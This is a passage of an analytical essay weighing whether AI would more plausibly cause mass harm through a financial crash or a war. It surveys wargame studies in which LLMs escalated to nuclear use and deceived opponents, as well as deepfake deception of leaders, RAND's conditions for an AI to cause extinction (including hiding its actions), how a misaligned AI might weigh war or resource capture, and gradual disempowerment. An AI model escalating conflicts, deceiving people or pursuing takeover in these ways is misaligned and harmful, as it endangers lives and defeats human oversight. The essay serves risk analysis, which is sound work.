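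Whatever the cause, shortages can begin quickly once deliveries stop. In September 2000, protesters against fuel taxes blocked British refineries and fuel depots. Within about a week, most petrol stations had run dry, some supermarkets were rationing bread and milk, and hospitals were cancelling operations. The protests then ended, so the episode doesn't show how the country would have coped with a month of shortages.

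We can only guess how many people a long payments failure would kill. People who depend on insulin or dialysis could be in danger within days. Most others would go hungry only if cash and electronic payments failed together for weeks, firms refused to deliver on credit, and the government did not step in. The government could promise to pay suppliers later, print emergency cash or ration food, as many governments have done in wartime. Because trucks, warehouses and power stations would still work, its task would be much easier than after a war that had destroyed them.

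The danger would probably be greatest in poor countries that import much of their food. Their governments might be unable to convince foreign suppliers that they would eventually pay, and a failure in the large banks that handle international payments could stop shipments even if the countries' own banks were working. Many families there have little food or money in reserve. If the failure affected many exporting countries at once, aid might also be slow to arrive.

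## Could AI cause or worsen a war?

AI could help cause a war in four ways. A government could give an AI the authority to launch weapons, or leaders could follow an AI's bad advice. An AI could also deceive leaders or corrupt the systems that warn them of an attack. AI-guided weapons could leave leaders so little time to decide that they make a fatal mistake.

Armies already use AI heavily. Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, reports in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of this year's war with Iran, using AI to track and sort them. But nobody has documented an AI starting a war, so the evidence comes from simulations, near-disasters that didn't involve AI, and arguments about how governments behave.

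### An AI with launch authority

Singer argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. An enemy could try to fool such a machine with false data, and engineers have found it very hard to make AI resist this. There are also no records of nuclear wars to train it on. Armies want AI mainly to find and hit moving targets, but most nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

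His main reason is political. He thinks leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives. A democratic leader who proposed it would probably lose office, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

Singer also cites law and diplomacy, but these are weaker barriers than he suggests. The law he mentions, US Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It contains no explicit ban or penalty, and it doesn't restrict how AI may influence the decision itself.

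In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) called the statement helpful. Singer thinks it was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered giving up that control.

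According to the US treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi went further last month and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, had complained in September that the "human in the loop" principle had no agreed definition and no means of enforcement (Kimball, 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

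Singer's political argument is much stronger, but it has an exception. A leader who expects to die in a surprise attack may want a system that will strike back anyway. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one called Perimeter, which could send launch orders to its missiles if the leadership stopped responding during a nuclear attack. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. Under North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. Neither requires AI, but both show that a leader can automate retaliation without giving up any power while alive.

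An AI could also try to take control of nuclear weapons without permission. This would be extremely difficult, because the main nuclear powers keep their launch systems on closed networks and require several people to act before a missile can be launched. An AI would probably find it easier to influence the people who give the orders.

### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*). But military strategists already use AI models for advice, and he expects them to do so more often. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three LLMs play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers to see how they reason in a crisis.

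The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. The crises included a dispute over minerals, a test of an alliance, and a warning that the enemy was about to strike first.

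On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would really do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender, through diplomatic protests and conventional attacks, to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action by how escalatory it was, but the models saw only the descriptions.

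He reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which strike military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear attacks, which destroy cities. Eight of the 30 available actions involved concessions or withdrawal, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. The table shows how often each model won against the others and how far it escalated across all its games.

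| Model | Games won | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threats | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 79% | 29% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 mostly avoided escalation and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but when there was one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. In one of these games, its reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but often went further once the crisis became nuclear. After one side made a nuclear threat or a more serious move, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

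### What a simulated leader can and cannot show

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore usually lost territory and brought nothing in return, which may explain why no model made one. Strategic threats counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave each side a reason to use one first.

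Simulated deaths did not affect who won. A side that launched an all-out attack could win if its opponent didn't do the same on that turn. In a real war, the victim's surviving submarines could still destroy the attacker's cities. Some of the instructions also encouraged extreme action. In one crisis, they included the claim that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

The game also included random accidents, which could make a nuclear move more escalatory than the model intended, but never less. A critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's moves. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of the game in which it expected to be attacked.

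Even the 95% figure is less striking than it sounds, because it counts every game in which any action reached the level of a tactical strike or higher, and two of the higher actions are only threats. Games also averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had a one in ten chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose actions at the tactical strike level or above at most 11% of the time.

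Payne can fairly reply that the rules don't explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. His study is good evidence that LLMs can reason their way to using nuclear weapons, deceive an opponent, and become much more aggressive when they run out of time, but weak evidence of how often they would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that LLMs chose nuclear strikes much less often. They gave eight LLMs, including GPT-5.2, 76 descriptions of crises and asked each to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8–22%. Each answer was a single decision, with no territory to win. If a model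 recommended a nuclear strike 1% of the time and a crisis required 31 independent decisions, there would still be a 27% chance of at least one such recommendation.

The models were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike sometimes and a non-nuclear option at other times. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports a difference that is harder to defend: some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

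Earlier models had shown similar tendencies. In wargames published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most LLMs escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use, while Lamparth and colleagues found that LLMs could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

One explanation is the models' training data. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to back down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

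Panda and Reddie also stress that games between LLMs provide evidence about LLMs, not people. Payne had no human players to compare the LLMs with, and people can escalate in games too. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The outcome shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled once it began. An LLM may make the same moves as a human player, but it has no family or country to lose.

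It is also unclear whether leaders would follow an AI's advice. Singer thinks they would not follow it blindly against their own judgement. Kimball worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over oneself, and about officers choosing from a list of options written by an AI. Both could be right, because a president might reject an AI's advice to launch but still act on an AI-written intelligence summary that makes the enemy look more hostile than it is. This influence would be harder to notice, because the president would feel the decision was entirely his own.

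### False alarms and deceived leaders

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew technicians couldn't find the missiles on radar, and thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five. He reported a false alarm, as the World Economic Forum's *Resilience, Peace and Security* (2018) recounts. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

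Petrov's reasoning works because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is one in 1,000 each year, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives one false alarm every ten years. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real one, so an officer who hears the alarm should assume it is probably false. But in a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack that year is one in ten, half the alarms would be real. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous when leaders already expect war.

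AI could make these systems better or worse. It might recognise sunlight on clouds more reliably than the Soviet software did, and even halving the number of false alarms would help a lot. But it might also make new mistakes that nobody understands and report them with great confidence. According to *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* (Waslekar, 2025), the five biggest nuclear powers say they keep AI out of their launch systems, but they already use it to detect threats and select targets.

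An attacker who wanted to fake a nuclear strike would usually have to fool several systems at once. The United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar, which work in different ways. Deceiving a leader directly would be easier. In 2008, after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the air force went on high alert for about a day. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

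Neither hoax needed AI, which can now imitate a minister's voice or face. Singer writes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. But such deceptions usually end as these two did, with governments phoning one another or issuing denials, and nobody firing a shot. To start a war, a deception would have to last longer than it takes to make a phone call, or its victims would have to distrust the denial.

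During the Cold War, strategists worried about "catalytic war", in which a third party tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other. AI would be well suited to this, because it could impersonate many people at once and hide who was responsible. Such a war might appeal to a terrorist group or to a state that expected to escape the worst of it.

### Weapons that shorten the time to decide

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of a missile attack and decide how to respond. Singer argues that AI-guided hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes. These weapons are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the target country may detect them later. People make worse decisions under time pressure. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed some of their most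 dangerous options in the first few days, but had time to reject them.

The problem of short warning times is real but older than modern AI. In 1983 the United States began stationing missiles in West Germany that could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Short warning times matter less to a country with missile submarines at sea. These submarines are very hard to destroy, so the country's leaders could wait for proof of an attack before responding. The danger is greatest for countries that fear losing their weapons or their leaders in the first strike.

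AI might also turn a conventional war nuclear by speeding it up. Forces that can find and hit thousands of targets a week could strike an air base or command post that the other side also uses for nuclear weapons. The other side might then think the enemy was trying to disarm it. Kimball says India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack doesn't always lead to nuclear retaliation.

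Some writers call a conflict that escalates at machine speed a "flash war", by analogy with a flash crash. Kimball wants governments to discuss automatic "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These firebreaks would be somewhat like circuit breakers, but each government would have to trust that its enemy's would work too.

### Arms races and miscalculation

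AI could make war more likely before anyone uses it in battle. Singer points out that countries have often felt safe with fewer weapons than their rivals. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, although the United States has 3,700. But many policymakers think the winner of the AI race will take everything, so falling even slightly behind may frighten them. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack while it still could.

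Misjudgements would make this worse. Spies can count ships and missiles, but they can't easily tell how good a rival's AI is or how it would perform in battle. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and Singer thinks these errors contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Before the First World War, generals expected new technology to favour whoever attacked first, but it favoured defenders, and the armies spent four years in trenches.

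Uncertainty might also make leaders more careful, since they can't be sure that an attack would succeed. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, without more information, powerful AI might be as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If today's risk were 0.5% a year, it would have an equal chance of becoming 0.05% or 5%. The average of those is about 2.5%, five times today's risk. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how likely either outcome is.

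In these cases, people start the war because of what they believe about AI. This can happen even if no AI is misaligned or misused, and none attacks or deceives anyone.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. The heat from burning cities could lift some of their soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. That soot would block sunlight for years, cooling the ground and shrinking harvests even in countries far from the war.

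In a 2022 study in Nature Food, Xia and colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects. The table shows three of their six scenarios.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
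| United States, Russia and their allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people who have food get just enough to survive. Its figures would be too high if countries kept trading or quickly changed what they grew. Researchers at ALLFED, an organisation that plans for global food disasters, have since argued that continued trade, rationing and foods that need little sunlight could prevent much of the famine.

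Other scientists question how much soot there would be. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot reached the stratosphere, too little to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties about what would burn, how much soot it would produce and how high the soot would rise.

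Estimates of direct deaths depend less on these disputes. Even without famine, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people. But a nuclear crisis might end after one or two tactical strikes, which could kill thousands. A conventional war between major powers could kill millions without nuclear weapons.

### Could it cause human extinction?

Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, summarised a 2025 study he led on whether AI could wipe out humanity. His team imagined an AI that could launch all the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000. They concluded that people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to kill everyone, that the warheads couldn't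 make all farmland radioactive, and that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team thought that engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases could, in principle, cause extinction. But it would not happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

1. The goal of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that could do it, such as missile launchers or chemical factories.
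3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people, because it would have to hunt down the survivors after society collapsed.

A published reply to RAND argues that RAND's analysis treats each weapon too separately from the loss of human control. An AI that already ruled over people would not need to kill everyone in a single war. It could order some of them to kill others or to build new weapons, and it could take as long as it liked. The reply also argues that a few people surviving a nuclear winter would be little comfort.

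This is a reasonable criticism of RAND's conclusion about AI in general, but it does little to show that nuclear war would be an AI's best way to cause human extinction. If an AI already controls humanity, the catastrophe has happened before any missile is launched. RAND also asked only about extinction, so its answer shouldn't reassure anyone about wars that kill most people but not all.

### Would a misaligned AI want a war?

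RAND's fourth requirement is also a reason for an AI to avoid war. An AI that depends on the human economy would lose even more from a nuclear war than from a market crash, because a war could also destroy its computers. A nuclear explosion high above a country could damage its power grid without hitting any city. Even a conventional war could be disastrous for AI, because most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China are most likely to fight.

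An AI might still gain from a smaller war far from its data centres, or from the fear of one. Frightened governments might give AI more money, more weapons and less supervision. But an AI that caused a crisis for this reason would have to keep it under control. Payne's models were bad at this, and their threats usually led to more escalation.

The argument also fails for an AI that doesn't care what happens later, and Payne's results provide some evidence for this. GPT-5.2 was restrained when it expected many more turns, but used nuclear weapons when the game was about to end. A military AI given only the task of winning one battle might behave similarly. It wouldn't want a nuclear war, but it might accept a high risk of one to avoid losing.

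A self-sufficient AI, if one ever existed, might want to destroy the people who could stop it. To do this with a nuclear war, it would have to protect its factories and robots from the explosions or start a war that spared them. A disease would leave the machines intact, so such an AI would have good reason to prefer disease to nuclear war.

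## Are a crash and a war the right alternatives to compare?

An AI that wanted money would usually prefer working markets to a crash, and an AI that wanted to kill people might prefer disease to nuclear war. Comparing only a crash and a war may therefore leave out the most likely ways for AI to do mass harm, and the question of which is more plausible is also ambiguous.

### Three meanings of "more plausible"

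Saying that a crash is more plausible than a war could mean that it is more likely to happen, that an AI set on doing harm would be more likely to choose it, or that it accounts for more expected harm (probability multiplied by damage). These meanings can give opposite answers, as the invented numbers in the table show.

| | Financial crisis caused by AI | Nuclear war caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
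| Chance of happening for any reason | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an AI set on mass harm would choose it | 2% | 5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths | 20,000 | 1 million |

In this example the crisis is 200 times as likely as the war, mostly because AI could cause one by accident. But an AI set on mass harm would choose war more often, and the war accounts for 50 times as many expected deaths as the crisis. For the two to be equal, the crisis would have to kill 5 million people, or the chance of war would have to fall to 0.002%.

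The answer also depends on how much harm counts as mass harm. Suppose one in 1,000 of these crises would kill at least a million people. The chance of a crisis that deadly would then be 0.02%, a fifth of the chance of the war. Someone who finds a crash more plausible may be comparing an ordinary financial crisis with an all-out nuclear war. A fairer comparison would use events of similar severity, such as a flash crash and a border clash.

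### Why nobody has defensible figures

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses burn down every year, but no comparable record exists for financial crises or wars caused by AI. Past financial crises show how often crises happen in general, but not how often AI will cause them, and two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war.

Any estimate therefore has to combine guesses about several steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give no probability of extinction and argue that each step from the first failure to the final catastrophe needs its own evidence. For a crash to kill many people, an AI would have to start it, the crash would have to become a crisis, the authorities would have to fail to contain it, and the crisis would have to be deadly. Giving each of these four steps a 10% chance produces a combined chance of 0.01%,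 while giving each a 50% chance produces 6.25%, which is 625 times as high.

Estimates of the total danger from AI vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several people's guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton's figure is 10–20%, but he says anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". People also disagree about whether "catastrophe" means extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. With so little agreement on the total, nobody can reliably estimate how much of it comes from crashes and how much from wars.

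### A crash as one step in a longer chain

A crash and a war are not always alternatives, because one can help cause the other. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk (a risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects). A decisive risk comes from a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

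Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have destroyed public trust, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. Riots follow, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

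The market crash comes in the middle of this story, so it makes little sense to ask whether the crash or the war is the real danger. Any estimate of expected deaths from the crash also depends on whether it includes deaths in the war. Those could outnumber all the other deaths, though the evidence that financial crises lead to wars is weak.

People would survive a market crash and could rebuild, so it is not a decisive risk. It is an accumulative risk only if the damage builds up faster than society repairs it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 20 in each financial crisis and regains 2 a year. If crises come every 43 years, as they typically have in rich countries, the country recovers fully each time. If they come every five years, its resilience reaches zero about 40 years after the first crisis. For crashes to become an accumulative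 risk, AI would therefore have to make crises much more frequent or much harder to recover from.

The historical evidence on whether the damage builds up is mixed. Some crises have led to better defences, such as the circuit breakers that American exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash. Others have left more public debt and more extreme politics, which could make the next crisis harder to manage.

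One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her point that trouble can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a financial collapse nor a regional war would by itself imply extinction, because people live in many places and can adapt.

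*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that gradual scenarios like Kasirzadeh's assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A severe financial crisis could well interrupt that progress by cutting investment in AI, so it might weaken society while also slowing the development of the AI that threatens it.

### An AI that gets rich instead

A misaligned AI might do better by leaving the economy intact. It could earn money lawfully and spend it on computers and influence, without risking that someone discovers a plot and shuts the AI down.

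The economist Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even an AI too strong for anyone to punish would often have reason to keep people productive. Thompson imagines a superintelligent AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, for example by limiting the AI's electricity, the AI does better to buy the zinc than to steal it.

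He then assumes the AI is too strong to punish. If several such AIs compete and people can move from one to another, an AI that takes too much will drive away the people it lives off. If a single AI rules everyone, it can still gain by leaving them enough to keep working. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year. The AI can take everything once, after which production stops, or it can take 30 every year. If it values each year's goods at 90% of the previous year's, the yearly 30 is worth 300, more than the 100 it could take now, so it leaves people working. If it values them at only 50%, the yearly 30 is worth 60, so it takes everything now.

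People could also protect themselves by producing only what they needed to survive unless the AI paid in advance, since it could not steal goods that did not exist yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI cares little about the future.

By this reasoning, a patient AI would avoid both a crash and a nuclear war, because either would destroy goods that it could otherwise take. The weak point is the assumption that the AI needs what people produce. If robots could do all the work more cheaply, people would merely be using land and energy that the AI wanted. Even if Thompson is right, life under the AI could be miserable, because it would take as much as it could without discouraging people from working. His argument also covers only deliberate harm, not AI traders that crash a market by accident.

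### Losing control while the economy grows

People could also lose control of their future without a crash, a war or any AI that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies have to attract workers and customers, and governments depend on taxes from people with jobs. Workers' pay equals about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending about 70%.

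If AI did most of the work, much less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge might lose business to faster rivals run by AI. Those rivals could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the shift to AI harder to stop.

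In the milder version of this scenario, people get richer but lose influence. If the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share of income falls from 95% to 20%, their income more than doubles, from 95 to 200, but AI systems or their owners direct the other 800. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities, even though total output rises.

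Kulveit and colleagues think this could become permanent and might even lead to extinction. The argument is plausible but untested. Workers have received close to 60% of American output for more than a century, despite many new machines, but none could replace human thought as broadly as AI might. People could also own shares in AI companies, or vote to tax them and share the proceeds. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may still be able to reverse the arrangement.

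People notice a market crash within minutes, and officials have tools for dealing with it. Gradual disempowerment could happen while share prices rose and unemployment benefits or other payments kept people comfortable, so they might not notice until they had too little influence to change it. The harm is also hard to compare with that of a crash or a war, because people could lose control without anyone dying.

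### Engineered diseases

Many people who study the worst outcomes from AI worry more about engineered pathogens, such as viruses altered to be deadlier or more contagious. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin examines eight weapons technologies that AI might improve and considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the most worrying in the near term. Both depend heavily on software and knowledge, which AI can supply, and both could allow small groups to do great damage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also lists biological weapons among the main fears, along with cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure.

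A pathogen can do more harm than a crash because it multiplies inside people. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the 20th round. Forced selling can also cause more forced selling, but a central bank can stop it by buying assets. Epidemics have no equivalent remedy, although isolation, vaccines and treatment can slow them. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, hundreds of times the main estimate of infant deaths in Africa from the financial crisis of 2007–08.

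A small group might also find it easier to make a pathogen than to obtain nuclear weapons, which governments guard closely. But even with instructions from an AI, someone would still have to get the materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the pathogen. It could spread to the attackers' own country, which would deter most governments and many terrorists. An AI that depended on people to run its power stations would have a similar reason not to release one.

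These obstacles make it hard to say whether an engineered pandemic is more likely than a financial crisis caused by AI. The argument that a pandemic is more dangerous rests mainly on how many people it could kill.

### What experts think

No expert survey or forecast from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a financial crisis caused by AI directly with a war caused by AI. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. They estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, first if companies and governments added no new precautions and then if they took affordable ones. The table gives the average estimates for five of the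 risks.

| Risk | No new precautions | Affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures cannot show whether a crash or a war is more likely, because the study had no separate category for either. A cyberattack on a bank and a biological weapon would both fall in the category for weapons and cyberattacks, while a simultaneous sell-off by AI traders would probably fall under risks from interacting AI agents.

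The definition of a catastrophe is also a problem. It required either more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion, so an expert could expect a catastrophe in which nobody died. American shares lost about 30 times that amount in one day this November, though the experts may not have counted falls in share prices.

The experts also judged finance to be one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with national security and information. This supports the concern about fraud and attacks on banks, but a disaster in a vulnerable sector would not necessarily kill the most people.

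Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may not be good forecasters. Some volunteered for the study, perhaps because they were already worried about AI, and they estimated the severity only of risks they knew well. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of a catastrophe, around 800 million deaths.

Martin comes closer to a direct comparison, though only for cases in which people misuse AI. He rates war as moderately plausible and highly severe. He rates a category called "decay", in which AI makes society more fragile, as highly plausible but low to moderate in severity. In one of his examples of decay, hackers release a computer virus against an enemy country's financial system. The virus spreads around the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money.

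These ratings fit the view that financial disaster is more likely than war but less deadly. However, decay also includes misinformation, unemployment and terrorism with AI-designed weapons, so the high rating may have little to do with finance. Martin says his scores come from intuition, not rigorous analysis. He also drew on a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated the chances of several AI disasters. The researchers rated their confidence in their answers at a median of 2 out of 7.
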